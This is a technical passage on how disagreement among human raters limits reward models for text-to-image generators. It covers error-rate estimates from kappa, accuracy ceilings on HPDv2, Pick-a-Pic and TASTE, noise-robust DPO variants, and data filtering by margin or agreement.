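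Experience with generated images is the hardest of these influences to isolate, because people gain it while they rate. It also varies within a profession. The four radiologists who compared real and synthetic chest X-rays side by side differed widely in accuracy. Experience may also introduce biases. Zhang and colleagues warn that raters recruited by a laboratory tend to favor new models.

A fair experiment would give designers and non-designers the same image pairs, wording and amount of time. Half of each group would receive training with feedback, and the other half would practise on the same images without feedback. If trained non-designers ranked the generators as the designers did, clear guidelines would be enough to reproduce the designers' choices. If the rankings still differed, the developer would have to decide whose preferences the generator should serve.

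## How disagreement limits what a reward model can learn

A reward model can learn only what the raters' choices have in common. If raters disagree because they sometimes click the wrong image, the model can still learn their shared preference from enough labels. We can estimate how many labels that takes from the rate of agreement. The rate of agreement also limits how well even a perfect reward model can score when tested against the raters' choices.

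### From kappa to a rater error rate

Suppose all raters prefer the same image in every pair, but each picks the other image with probability η, independently of everyone else. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − η)² + η² = 1 − 2η(1 − η).

With randomised sides, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is twice the agreement minus one:

κ = 1 − 4η(1 − η) = (1 − 2η)², which gives η = (1 − √κ) / 2.

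A kappa of 0.25 therefore means that each rater errs on a quarter of the pairs. The two raters disagree more often, on 37.5% of pairs, because a mistake by only one of them produces a disagreement.

The next table applies the formula to agreement figures from four datasets. The error rates and the last column are not in the papers.

| Raters | Agreement | Kappa | Error rate η | Labels needed on close pairs, relative to error-free raters |
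|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 annotators, all test pairs | 78.1% | 0.56 | 12.5% | 1.8 times |
| ImageReward annotators | 65.3% | 0.31 | 22.3% | 3.3 times |
| *DesignPref* designers | 62.4% | 0.25 | 25.1% | 4.0 times |
| *TASTE* designers | 57.6% | 0.15 | 30.5% | 6.6 times |

These rates are not unusual. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference pairs for language models are noisy. If all of that noise came from raters making errors independently, two raters would agree on 52% to 68% of pairs.

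### What errors cost in labels

The last column of the table reflects how errors affect a close vote. Suppose 55% of people prefer image A and the error rate is 25%. Image A then receives 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 52.5% of the clicks. The errors halve its lead over an even split but barely change the random variation in the votes. A 95% confidence interval would therefore need about 1,530 clicks to exclude an even split, compared with about 380 if there were no errors. In general, an error rate of η multiplies the lead by 1 − 2η, so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2η)². If kappa reflects only such errors, this factor equals 1 / κ.

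Clear pairs need even more labels if the aim is to measure how far apart the images are. For a true gap of two points on the Bradley–Terry scale, an error rate of 25% raises the number of labels needed about eightfold. The occasional vote for the weaker image would be good evidence about the size of the gap if labelers made no errors, but at this error rate most such votes are mistakes. Developers who only need to know which image is better need far fewer labels on these pairs.

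Errors also distort the scores themselves, and no amount of data corrects this. Wang and colleagues show that a reward model trained in the ordinary way learns the observed vote, errors included:

σ(learned gap) = (1 − η) p + η (1 − p),

where p is the probability that an error-free rater would prefer the first image. With an error rate of 25%, a true gap of one point becomes 0.47, two points become 0.80 and four become 1.05. No gap can exceed 1.10. The better image still comes out ahead in each pair, but the gaps no longer add up. If A leads B by two points and B leads C by two, the labels call for gaps of 0.80 and 0.80, but only 1.05 between A and C. No three scores can satisfy all of these, so the model has to settle for a compromise.

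Wang and colleagues propose a loss that builds in the error rate:

loss = −log[ (e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1) ], with a = η / (1 − η),

where Δ is the chosen image's score minus the rejected one's. Under the ordinary loss, a label changes the model most when it contradicts a confident prediction. Under this one, such a label has almost no effect, since it is probably a mistake.

The true error rate is usually unknown. Wang and colleagues prove that setting it too high does no harm, assuming that error-free raters would all choose the same image. When tastes differ, setting it too high can exaggerate how much people agree. Suppose careful raters split 70–30 because of taste. The correct gap between the images' scores is 0.85 points, but a developer who assumed an error rate of 25% would get a gap of 2.2, as if 90% of people preferred the first image.

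### Where the error rate misleads

Real pairs are not equally difficult. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, use a more general model that starts from the vote on each pair. If a share q of raters prefer one image, its lead is μ = 2q − 1, and two raters disagree with probability (1 − μ²) / 2. Kappa for that pair is then μ², and for a whole dataset

κ = the average of (2q − 1)² over all pairs.

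Whatever the reasons for the votes, a kappa of 0.25 could mean a 75–25 split on every pair, or unanimity on a quarter of the pairs and an even split on the rest. In the second case, collecting four times as many labels per pair would not help, because one label is enough for each unanimous pair and no number of labels will reveal a shared preference on the others.

Shared mistakes make the estimated error rate too low. Suppose raters err independently 25% of the time on 90% of pairs, but on the other 10% they all miss the same flaw and choose the wrong image. Their perfect agreement on those pairs raises kappa from 0.25 to 0.325, so the formula gives an error rate of 21.5% when the true rate is 32.5%. Collecting more labels with the same shared mistakes would only reinforce those mistakes in the reward model.

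Differences of taste produce an "error rate" even if nobody makes a mistake. In the earlier example of a firm 75–25 split in taste, the formula again gives 25%. A reward model that isn't given the judge's identity will learn the majority's taste. Extra labels will make it learn that taste more precisely, which serves the minority worse.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous votes can't separate these explanations. If a pair splits 75–25, up to half of the answers could come from people who saw no difference and had to guess. Stable differences between people could account for all of the remaining disagreement or none of it. Two additions to the data would settle the question. Letting people decline to choose reveals the hidden ties. Asking the same people twice reveals the stable differences, because

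disagreement between people − disagreement between one person's two answers = τ / 2,

where τ is the variance between people in their average answer, counting the two images as +1 and −1.

In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues tested rules for deciding whether to average out a disagreement, train personal models or ask further questions. Rules based on anonymous votes did little better than chance, even with 512 votes per pair. Only a combination of repeats and abstentions reliably led to the right decision. The simulated data were built to match the theory, so they don't show how often each kind of disagreement occurs in practice. But the results suggest that most image datasets, which have a single vote per pair, contain too little information to choose between the three remedies.

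### The accuracy of a perfect predictor

Researchers usually test a reward model by counting how often it picks the same image as a human label. Consider a perfect predictor that always picks the image most people prefer. Against one new person's choice, its accuracy is the average of max(q, 1 − q) over all pairs. Kappa alone doesn't determine this average, but it does set limits:

(1 + κ) / 2 ≤ accuracy of a perfect predictor ≤ (1 + √κ) / 2.

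When raters agree with a kappa of 0.25, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach in predicting a single rater's choice is between 62.5% and 75%. It is 75% if votes are equally lopsided on every pair, and 62.5% if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split.

The lower limit is the agreement between two raters, so a perfect predictor matches a rater at least as often as another rater does, and can match more often. Many researchers have assumed that agreement between people is the most a model can achieve, but Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) disproved this with a large set of simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Models were especially likely to exceed the agreement between annotators when the annotators were noisy and followed different underlying rules.

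The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy also depends on what counts as the right answer. If each rater independently errs on 25% of pairs, a perfect predictor scores 75% against one rater's choices but 90% against the majority of five. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, makes this distinction for models that recognise emotions in text, and warns against comparing a score measured against individual raters with a ceiling calculated for majority votes, or the reverse.

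It is hard to estimate the ceiling from a few votes per item, because the votes of a small panel look more one-sided than opinion in the population it comes from. If five people vote by tossing coins, the majority averages 69%, which an analyst could mistake for a shared preference. Inoshita's main dataset has about 3.4 annotators per text. With seven emotion categories, estimates of the lowest possible error rate ranged from 26% to 39%, depending only on the statistical method. The 26% estimate used the observed vote shares without correction. The same classifier could therefore appear to have plenty of room for improvement or almost none.

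Inoshita also points out that it is circular to calculate the ceiling and test the model on the same people's votes. To avoid this, Inoshita proposes splitting each item's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the ceiling and one for testing the model.

### The published ceilings for *TASTE*

The *TASTE* results contain this kind of circularity. Zhu and colleagues give two ceilings for models that predict the majority vote of five designers. The first, 74.1%, is the average share of the panel on the winning side. The second assumes a model that is right on every 5–0 and 4–1 pair and guesses on the 3–2 pairs:

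0.173 + 0.361 + 0.5 × 0.466 = 0.767.

The first figure is too high because it counts each designer's own vote. A designer matches the other four only about 60% of the time, counting ties as half.

The better comparison is with a sixth designer who took no part in the vote. Estimating that designer's accuracy requires a model of how designers vote, and the table compares two that are not in the paper. The first assumes that every designer has a 30.5% chance of erring on any pair. The second assumes that the share of designers who favor a design varies from pair to pair, following a beta distribution that gives the same kappa. The previous section's estimate of 61% came from this second model.

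| | Observed | Same error rate on every pair | Pairs differ in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 splits | 17.3% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| 4–1 splits | 36.1% | 38.6% | 35.8% |
| 3–2 splits | 46.6% | 44.9% | 46.8% |
| A sixth designer matches the majority | – | 63% | 61% |
| A perfect predictor matches the majority | – | 83% | 76% |

The second model fits the observed splits better, so some pairs are probably harder than others, though the model with a constant error rate fits almost as well. A perfect predictor would match a single new designer's choices only about 66% to 70% of the time.

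Zhu and colleagues' second ceiling, 76.7%, is close to the 76% in the last column, partly by coincidence. A perfect predictor would sometimes be wrong about a 4–1 pair, because four designers can make the same mistake, and would do better than guessing on 3–2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues warn that accuracy above 78% on their data probably means that test answers leaked into the training data. But if errors were equally common on all pairs, a model could reach 83% without leakage, so the warning is reasonable but not certain to be right.

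Zhu and colleagues describe their trained network, which scored 61.1%, as about 13 points short of an individual designer, but it is about level with a sixth designer. A perfect predictor would still score 15 to 22 points higher than the network.

The results by vote split are less encouraging. The estimates for a sixth designer use the model in which pairs differ in difficulty.

| Vote split | One designer, own vote counted | A sixth designer, estimated | Trained network | Best simpler network |
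|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 74% | 65.3% | 67.7% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 64% | 60.0% | 56.4% |
| 3–2 | 60% | 55% | 60.2% | 55.8% |
| All pairs | 74.1% | 61% | 61.1% | 58.3% |

The simpler network scores each image separately and compares the scores, as an ordinary reward model does. The better network processes both images together. Most of its advantage comes from the 3–2 pairs, and it is slightly worse on unanimous pairs. Zhu and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the network learned a sharper decision rule that occasionally goes too far on clear cases.

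Chance is another possible explanation. A network that had learned more about the designers' shared taste should improve most on unanimous pairs, because those labels are the best evidence of that taste. A 3–2 label often depends on which five designers took part. Since this network was also the best of several on the same validation pairs, its accuracy on new pairs might be closer to the simpler network's 58%.

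### One reward model on four test sets

Accuracy figures from different test sets cannot be compared without similar adjustments. Ma and colleagues tested HPSv3 on four sets whose labels came from different kinds of raters.

| Test set | Accuracy of HPSv3 | Source of the labels | Published human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 66.8% | Rankings by trained annotators | 65.3% between two annotators |
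| Pick-a-Pic | 72.8% | The user who wrote the prompt | 68.0% for outside experts |
| HPDv2 | 85.4% | Ten annotators per prompt | 78.1% between two annotators, 85.0% between one annotator and the average ranking |
| HPDv3 | 76.9% | 9 to 19 annotators per pair | – |

Ma and colleagues also trained versions of the model on each older dataset alone to find out how much its accuracy depends on the training data. They report the accuracy of each version in their supplement.

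| Training data | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% | 66.6% |
| ImageReward | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Full HPSv3 mixture | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

Reward models score highest on HPDv2 whatever data they were trained on, so its pairs must be easier. Many of them match an image from a strong generator with one from a much weaker generator. An older aesthetic predictor, which scores images without reading the prompt, is right on 76.8% of HPDv2 pairs but only 59.9% of HPDv3 pairs.

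HPSv3's 85.4% accuracy on HPDv2 may already be at the ceiling. The average ranking of ten people, which is close to a perfect predictor, matches an individual annotator on 85.0% of pairs. This is within the range of 78.1% to 87.5% that the agreement rate implies for a perfect predictor. If the test compares models with individual annotators' choices, HPSv3 has almost no room to improve. If it compares them with the average ranking, a perfect predictor could score close to 100%, and HPSv3 is only about as good as one annotator.

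HPSv3's low score of 66.8% on ImageReward probably reflects the labels more than the model. The images all come from Stable Diffusion, so the two in a pair tend to be similar in quality. Annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, which implies that a perfect predictor would score between 65% and 78%. HPSv3 could therefore be anywhere from 11 points below the ceiling to roughly level with it. The true ceiling may be somewhat higher, because Xu and colleagues took the test prompts from annotators who agreed with the researchers more than the other annotators did.

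Xu and colleagues also report that an annotator agrees with the majority of annotators on only 53.9% of pairs, which is less often than an annotator agrees with one other annotator. This figure might have narrowed the range above, but it is hard to believe because a majority should be easier to match than an individual. The calculation may have counted tied votes as mismatches.

Training on the right population matters more on Pick-a-Pic, where the version trained on that dataset beats the other two single-dataset versions by about six points with the same architecture. The scoring system also raises the figures. A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's label and half a point if only one of them is a tie. Kirstain and colleagues give 56.8% as the score of a random classifier. Always predicting a tie would earn the same score if 13.6% of the labels were ties. HPSv3's 72.8% is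 therefore about 16 points above the random baseline, although it is about 23 points above 50%.

When Ma and colleagues replaced CLIP, an older image-and-text model, with a larger vision-language model and kept the same training data, accuracy on HPDv3 rose from 63.5% to 76.9%, so disagreement among raters was not what had limited earlier models on that dataset. The same change added only about three points on HPDv2, which is consistent with a test set that left little room for improvement.

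HPSv3 probably still has room to improve its accuracy on HPDv3. The paper reports an average "convergence" among annotators of 76.5%, almost the same as the model's accuracy, but this figure does not set a limit. Convergence can't be ordinary agreement, because the paper gives a convergence of 59.9% for HPDv2, where Wu and colleagues found that two annotators agree on 78.1% of pairs. Even if it were agreement, a model's accuracy could exceed it. Labels from panels of 9 to 19 people are also more predictable than single votes.

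To deal with unreliable labels, HPSv3 predicts a range of possible scores for each image instead of a single number, and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the ranges of the two images being compared. Compared with the ordinary loss, this added 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic and 0.1 to 0.7 points on the other sets. The Pick-a-Pic test described by Kirstain and colleagues has 500 pairs, so the largest gain is about 11 pairs. Such a loss can make a model less confident about pairs that annotators disagree on, but it can't recover a preference that the labels don't contain.

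### How a model can beat a person

On Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues' reward model PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts, a result they call superhuman. On HPDv2, Wu and colleagues report 83.3% accuracy for HPS v2, a predecessor of HPSv3, while two annotators agree 78.1% of the time.

Neither result requires a model to judge images better than people do. Suppose again that raters share a preference but err 25% of the time. One rater matches another on 62.5% of pairs, because both of them make mistakes. A model that identifies the shared preference on 90% of pairs matches a rater on

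0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of them.

The model outperforms the human if it identifies the shared preference more than 75% of the time. It can do so because training averages over thousands of people's choices, and their separate mistakes cancel out. The model can also outperform a person when raters differ in taste, because a person predicting a stranger's choice is influenced by their own unusual preferences, while the model can predict what most people would like.

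Kirstain and colleagues point instead to the idea behind each prompt, which the users knew and the experts did not, and conclude that PickScore's success shows the importance of collecting labels from real users. They may be right, but the model had no access to the users' intentions either. Averaging alone would have given it an advantage, even if the users had no special knowledge. The model could also learn regularities that an expert might not know about, such as users' preference for images made with a guidance scale of 9 over 3 (the scale controls how closely the generator follows the prompt).

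The evidence that PickScore outperforms people is also weak. The 2.5-point gap amounts to about a dozen of the 500 test pairs, and each accuracy has a margin of error of about four points. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, so their accuracy may not represent that of people who know these applications' users well.

On HPDv2, HPS v2 predicts an annotator's preferences better than another annotator does. But Wu and colleagues point out that a single annotator matches the average ranking 85.0% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the model. The human figure is slightly inflated if the average includes that annotator's own ranking. In Xu and colleagues' data, the ImageReward model and a second annotator each match an annotator on 65.3% of pairs.

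If human labels contain independent errors, a model's measured accuracy understates how often it identifies the shared preference, as in the example where 90% appears as 70%. For tasks with a right answer, *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on true accuracy. The bound can fail when the same images fool both the training raters and the test raters, because a reward model that has learned the training raters' mistakes is then scored as correct for repeating them.

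Researchers can also raise the highest score a model can reach by removing contested pairs from the test. *RubricRM* (2026), which presents a reward model for image generation and editing, reports wrong labels in the GenAI-Bench test set. Three experts relabelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed with the original label. If each of the four labels had a 25% chance of being wrong, about 32% of pairs would remain, and 99% of their labels would be correct. A perfect predictor would then score 99% instead of 75%. The filtered test reveals a model's plain mistakes better, but it can't measure how well the model handles pairs people disagree on. If the four labels differed because of taste, the filter would mostly keep pairs on which all four people shared the majority's view.

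## What unreliable labels do to the trained generator

Diffusion-DPO trains the generator directly on raters' choices, so a wrong label makes the generator more likely to produce images like the worse one in the pair. One wrong label among hundreds of thousands has little effect, but if a large share of the labels are wrong, they can cancel much of the benefit of tuning.

### Reversing labels on purpose

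In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reversed a random 10, 20 or 30% of the labels in Pick-a-Pic to measure how much label errors harm a generator trained on them. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on the altered data, then scored the generators' images with ImageReward.

Each reversed pair should roughly cancel a correct one, so reversing a share f of the labels should leave 1 − 2f of the signal. The table compares this prediction with the share of the improvement that remained, which is not given in the paper.

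| Labels reversed | Stable Diffusion 1.5, score | Gain kept | SDXL, score | Gain kept | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | −0.15 | – | 0.51 | – | – |
| 0% | 0.16 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 65% | 0.79 | 78% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.00 | 48% | 0.70 | 53% | 60% |
| 30% | −0.05 | 32% | 0.66 | 42% | 40% |

SDXL is close to the prediction, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 loses more of its gain than predicted. Part of the reason may be that the loss reacts most strongly to labels that contradict the model's confident predictions, so reversed labels have more influence as training goes on. Chance could also explain some of the gap. The paper reports one score per setting, and a change of 0.03 in a single score would move the share of the gain that Stable Diffusion 1.5 keeps by about ten percentage points. Results on three other automatic scores are similar for this generator,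 with 70–73% of the gain left when 10% of labels are reversed, 53–54% at 20% and 29–33% at 30%.

At 30%, the generator still scored higher on all four measures than it did before tuning, although Zhang and colleagues call the result a total deterioration.

The labels in the 0% row also contain errors, since people made them, but this doesn't affect the prediction. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, reversing a random 10% of all labels would raise the error rate to 26%. The signal would fall from 60% to 48% of its error-free level, which is again a loss of one fifth.

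Random reversals differ from real disagreement, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Real errors are probably more common on close pairs, where they do less harm. Suppose half of the pairs are clear, and each clear pair contributes four times as much to the training signal as a close one. If 20% of all labels are wrong at random, 60% of the signal remains. If the same number of errors all fall on close pairs, 84% remains.

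A generator's score also depends on whose preferences the metric reflects. ImageReward was trained on rankings by another group of raters, so a generator that moved towards an unusual taste would score lower on it even if people with that taste liked its images better.

### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

Developers who know how often labels are wrong can build the error rate into the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for one such method, Robust-DPO. If each label is wrong with probability ε,

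robust loss = [ (1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w) ] / (1 − 2ε),

where L(w, l) is the ordinary loss for a winner w and a loser l, and L(l, w) is the loss with the two swapped. Averaging over the possible errors shows why this works. With probability 1 − ε the label is right and the formula applies as written. With probability ε the label is wrong and the two images trade places. In the average, the terms with L(l, w) cancel, which leaves

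[ (1 − ε)² − ε² ] L(w, l) / (1 − 2ε) = L(w, l).

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss that error-free labels would have given. At the start of training, the correction restores the strength of the signal but also amplifies the noise, because it multiplies the gradient from every label, including the wrong ones, by 1 / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate. For an error rate of 20%, this factor is 1.67.

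*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes a more cautious variant, cDPO, which treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε instead of 1. Training then stops widening the gap between the two images' scores once the gap matches that probability.

When trained on the original Pick-a-Pic labels, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an ImageReward score of 0.20 with Robust-DPO and 0.16 with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. SDXL scored 0.93 and 0.87, respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that methods designed for random noise can't solve the problem of minority preferences. This is plausible because Robust-DPO's formula uses the same error rate for every pair.

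But the errors don't have to be equally common in both directions. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that one-sided errors are equivalent to a uniform error rate. Suppose the first output in a pair is better 80% of the time, and a rater favors first outputs. The rater makes no mistakes on those pairs but gets half of the others wrong. Swapping the order of the outputs at random turns this into a uniform error rate of 10%. The swap doesn't affect training, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

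Nishimori and colleagues also avoid the need to know ε. They use losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same constant K, where z is the score gap in favour of the labelled winner. With errors, the average loss becomes

(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(z) + εK,

so whatever minimizes the error-free loss also minimizes this one. They tested the idea on handwritten digits and language models, not on image generators. Their proof also assumes that errors are no more common on close pairs than on clear ones.

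For diffusion models, *DeDPO* (2026) uses a small set of trusted human labels to correct a larger set of AI-generated labels, without assuming that the errors follow a particular pattern.

### Giving less weight to suspect labels

Adaptive-DPO, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, looks for suspect labels during training. It compares several versions of the generator, namely the current one and running averages of its earlier weights. For each pair, ℓ_m measures how much more version m favours the labelled winner over the loser than the frozen copy does. The method then calculates

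c = 1 − average of σ(ρ ℓ_m), s = variance of ℓ_m, u = s × c, weight = 1 / (1 + k u),

where ρ and k are constants. The value of c is high when the versions favour the image that the rater rejected, and s is high when the versions differ from one another. With k = 10, the setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a pair with u = 0.1 counts half as much as a pair with u = 0. The method also demands a wider gap on pairs with a low u. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels, reversed pairs were more common at higher values of u.

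The paper calls c "intra-annotator confidence" and s "inter-annotator stability", but neither measures an annotator's confidence or the agreement between annotators. Pick-a-Pic has only one label per pair, so the method can measure only how far a label departs from what the generator has learned from the other labels.

The next table compares ImageReward scores on Pick-a-Pic's validation prompts, all without added errors.

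| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 0.51 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Robust-DPO | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred images alone | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Diffusion-DPO after majority relabelling | 0.32 | – |
| Adaptive-DPO | 0.43 | 0.95 |

For majority relabelling, Zhang and colleagues combined the human label with labels from four automatic scorers and kept the label that at least three of the five shared. One of the scorers was ImageReward, which gave this method an advantage in the comparison, but the method still scored lower than Adaptive-DPO.

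Adaptive-DPO resists random label errors well. With 30% of labels reversed, it scored 0.31 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is 79% of its gain with the original labels and more than ordinary Diffusion-DPO achieved with no reversals. It is less clear that its advantage on the original labels comes from handling minority preferences better. On SDXL, it beat Robust-DPO by only 0.02. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the result depended heavily on the weighting formula, and one sigmoid-based alternative scored 0.07, worse than ordinary Diffusion-DPO. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the preferred images alone scored 0.31, so much of the improvement is possible without comparing preferred and rejected images.

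### Labels that record how close the vote was

If a panel has judged each pair, developers can use the vote share as a soft label instead of naming a single winner. Most public datasets lack such votes, so *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the shares with PickScore. Its method, SmPO-Diffusion, scores both images, takes the higher-scoring one as the winner and converts the two scores into a probability p. It then multiplies the gap in the Diffusion-DPO loss by a factor proportional to 2p − 1, so a pair with p = 0.5 has no effect on training.

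This differs from an ordinary soft label in two ways. A true 50–50 label would push the generator towards treating the two images alike, whereas here the pair contributes nothing to training. More importantly, PickScore's preference replaces the human label whenever the two disagree. The method therefore represents one model's estimate of how close the images are, rather than how people actually divided. The formula also compresses the scores into a range one unit wide, so p can't exceed 73% even for the most lopsided pair in the dataset.

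Lu and colleagues report better automatic scores than rival methods with less training. They also changed how Diffusion-DPO reconstructs the denoising steps, so the main results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the soft labels.

### Filtering by margin

Another option is to remove doubtful pairs before training. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, present a method called FiFA, which ranks pairs by

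|r_w − r_l| + α × (prompt quality) + γ × log(distance to similar prompts).

The score used to select image pairs combines the gap between the two images' PickScores, a language model's rating of the prompt's quality, and a term that favours unusual prompts. When pairs were selected by the PickScore gap alone, the prompts were less varied and of lower quality than those in the full dataset.

Yang and colleagues kept 5,000 of about 850,000 pairs and tuned SDXL on them. Across 400 prompts, human annotators preferred this model's images 54.8% of the time and those from SDXL tuned on all the pairs 37.0% of the time. If each prompt counts as one verdict, the 95% confidence interval for the 17.8-point lead runs from about 9 to 27 points. Training on the subset took 18 GPU hours, compared with 1,760 for the full set.

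The full-data model was a released checkpoint, while Yang and colleagues chose their own training settings for the other, so the two models also differed in more than their data. Their comparison of subsets is better evidence that the margin matters. Random subsets did worse than FiFA's, and subsets of small-margin pairs did worst.

The automatic scores warrant caution because Yang and colleagues used PickScore both to select the data and to evaluate the outcome. They repeated the experiment on HPDv2, selecting pairs with the HPSv2 reward model. SDXL tuned on those pairs scored higher on HPSv2 than SDXL tuned on all the data (27.26 versus 26.98), but lower on PickScore (22.24 versus 22.32), where it was also slightly below the untuned model (22.28).

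FiFA also filters pairs without checking for wrong labels. It removes pairs whose two images have similar PickScores and ignores which image scored higher, so a pair stays in the data even if the rater chose the image with the much lower score.

### Filtering by agreement or consistency

HPDv3 filters by the raters' votes, keeping new comparisons only if their confidence reached 0.95. Confidence depends on more than the vote share. In two examples from Ma and colleagues, a pair with an 8–1 vote has a confidence of 0.98, while a pair on which nearly all 19 raters agreed has a confidence of 0.95.

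Suppose a simplified filter keeps only pairs on which at least eight of nine raters agree. It would keep about 77% of the pairs on which the population splits 90–10, 20% of those that split 70–30 and 7% of those that split 60–40. All the surviving pairs would look nearly unanimous, so the reward model would probably learn exaggerated gaps for those on which the population is more evenly split. The dataset comparisons in the HPSv3 supplement don't include HPDv3 with and without the threshold, so they can't show how much the filter helped.

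*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) tests a stricter requirement on pairs from Pick-a-Pic. The winner must score at least as high as the loser on three automatic measures, one for aesthetics and two for the match with the prompt. The paper also tests two looser filters, which let the winner score lower on aesthetics by up to 0.5 or 1 point. A reward model trained on the filtered pairs then guided the tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

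| Filter | Pairs kept | Reward model's correlation with aesthetics | Reward model's correlation with prompt match | Tuned generator: aesthetics | Tuned generator: following prompts (GenEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 511,840 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 5.77 | 45.7 |
| Strict | 101,573 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 6.39 | 45.8 |
| Up to 0.5 behind | 168,539 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 5.95 | 48.4 |
| Up to 1 behind | 201,885 | −0.12 | 0.45 | 5.75 | 48.6 |

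The strictest filter made the reward model overfit to aesthetics and give little weight to the prompt. The resulting generator followed prompts no worse than one trained without a filter, but less well than those trained with looser filters. The middle filter setting gave the highest PickScore.

Such a filter removes errors, but it also imposes the scorer's preferences on the data by requiring the winner to have the higher aesthetic score. In nearly half of the original pairs, the winner had the lower score, so the score predicted people's choices little better than a coin toss. A small change in the threshold reversed whether the reward model favored or penalized aesthetics. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) objects that keeping only pairs without such conflicts wastes data. It also explains the problem these filters address, which is that training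 on a winner with one weak aspect can make the generator worse at that aspect.

Evidence from language models favours removing suspect labels over reversing them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. One method flagged a label if a majority of six reward models voted against it. Removing the flagged labels raised the tuned model's average reward on all four datasets, while reversing them raised it on one and lowered it on three. Reversal is better than removal only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong, and when people really disagree about a pair, there is no wrong label to correct.

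### Whether minority labels are errors

Zhang and colleagues recognise that some minority labels are mistakes and others are valid but unusual preferences, and they want to reduce the influence of both. In one example, they asked 25 people to compare two images for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat". Eighteen preferred the left image, but the Pick-a-Pic label favours the right one. By their standard this label harms training, but the person who gave it also wrote the prompt and may have known better than the 18 what the picture should show.

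Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training on a general standard of beauty narrows artistic expression. They criticise HPDv3 in particular, because its confidence threshold discards the disagreements where unconventional preferences would appear.

One test of reward models used 300 photo captions, which an AI model rewrote to request qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Generators produced one image from each original caption and one from the rewritten caption. A vision-language model, whose ratings agreed well with human ones (weighted kappa 0.80), decided which image better fitted the rewritten caption. The table shows how often other models gave that image the higher score.

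| Model | Trained on preferences? | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

When the prompt asked for the less conventional of two images, the reward model HPSv3 still chose the more conventional one 62% of the time. Several of the reward models were built from BLIP and CLIP, which only measure how well an image matches a text. The reward models' failures therefore probably come from preference training and not from an inability to understand the prompts.

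The result also holds for real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 deliberately unpolished photographs and generated a clean version of each. Even when the prompt specified the unpolished style, HPSv3 scored the clean version 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

Some tuned generators show the same tendency. DanceFlux is a version of the Flux generator tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. When given the rewritten prompt, it produced an image that fitted that prompt better than its ordinary image in only about 36% of cases. When asked for angry faces, it scored 0.27 for showing the right emotion, compared with 0.51 for the version of Flux it started from. For happy faces, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.50. But a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore was not significantly worse than the original at following the rewritten prompts, so the damage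 depends on the reward model.

These tests are strong evidence that some reward models override explicit requests, but weaker evidence that agreement filters cause the problem. HPSv2.1 also did badly, although each of its training pairs had only one judge. HPSv3's annotators were told not to consider only how well an image matched the prompt, which could have produced the same bias without a filter. A request for a blurred photograph also has a fairly clear right answer, so ignoring it is different from siding with the majority on a matter of taste. A direct test would train two reward models on the same panel's votes, one with the contested pairs and one without, and compare their scores on Guo and colleagues' prompts.

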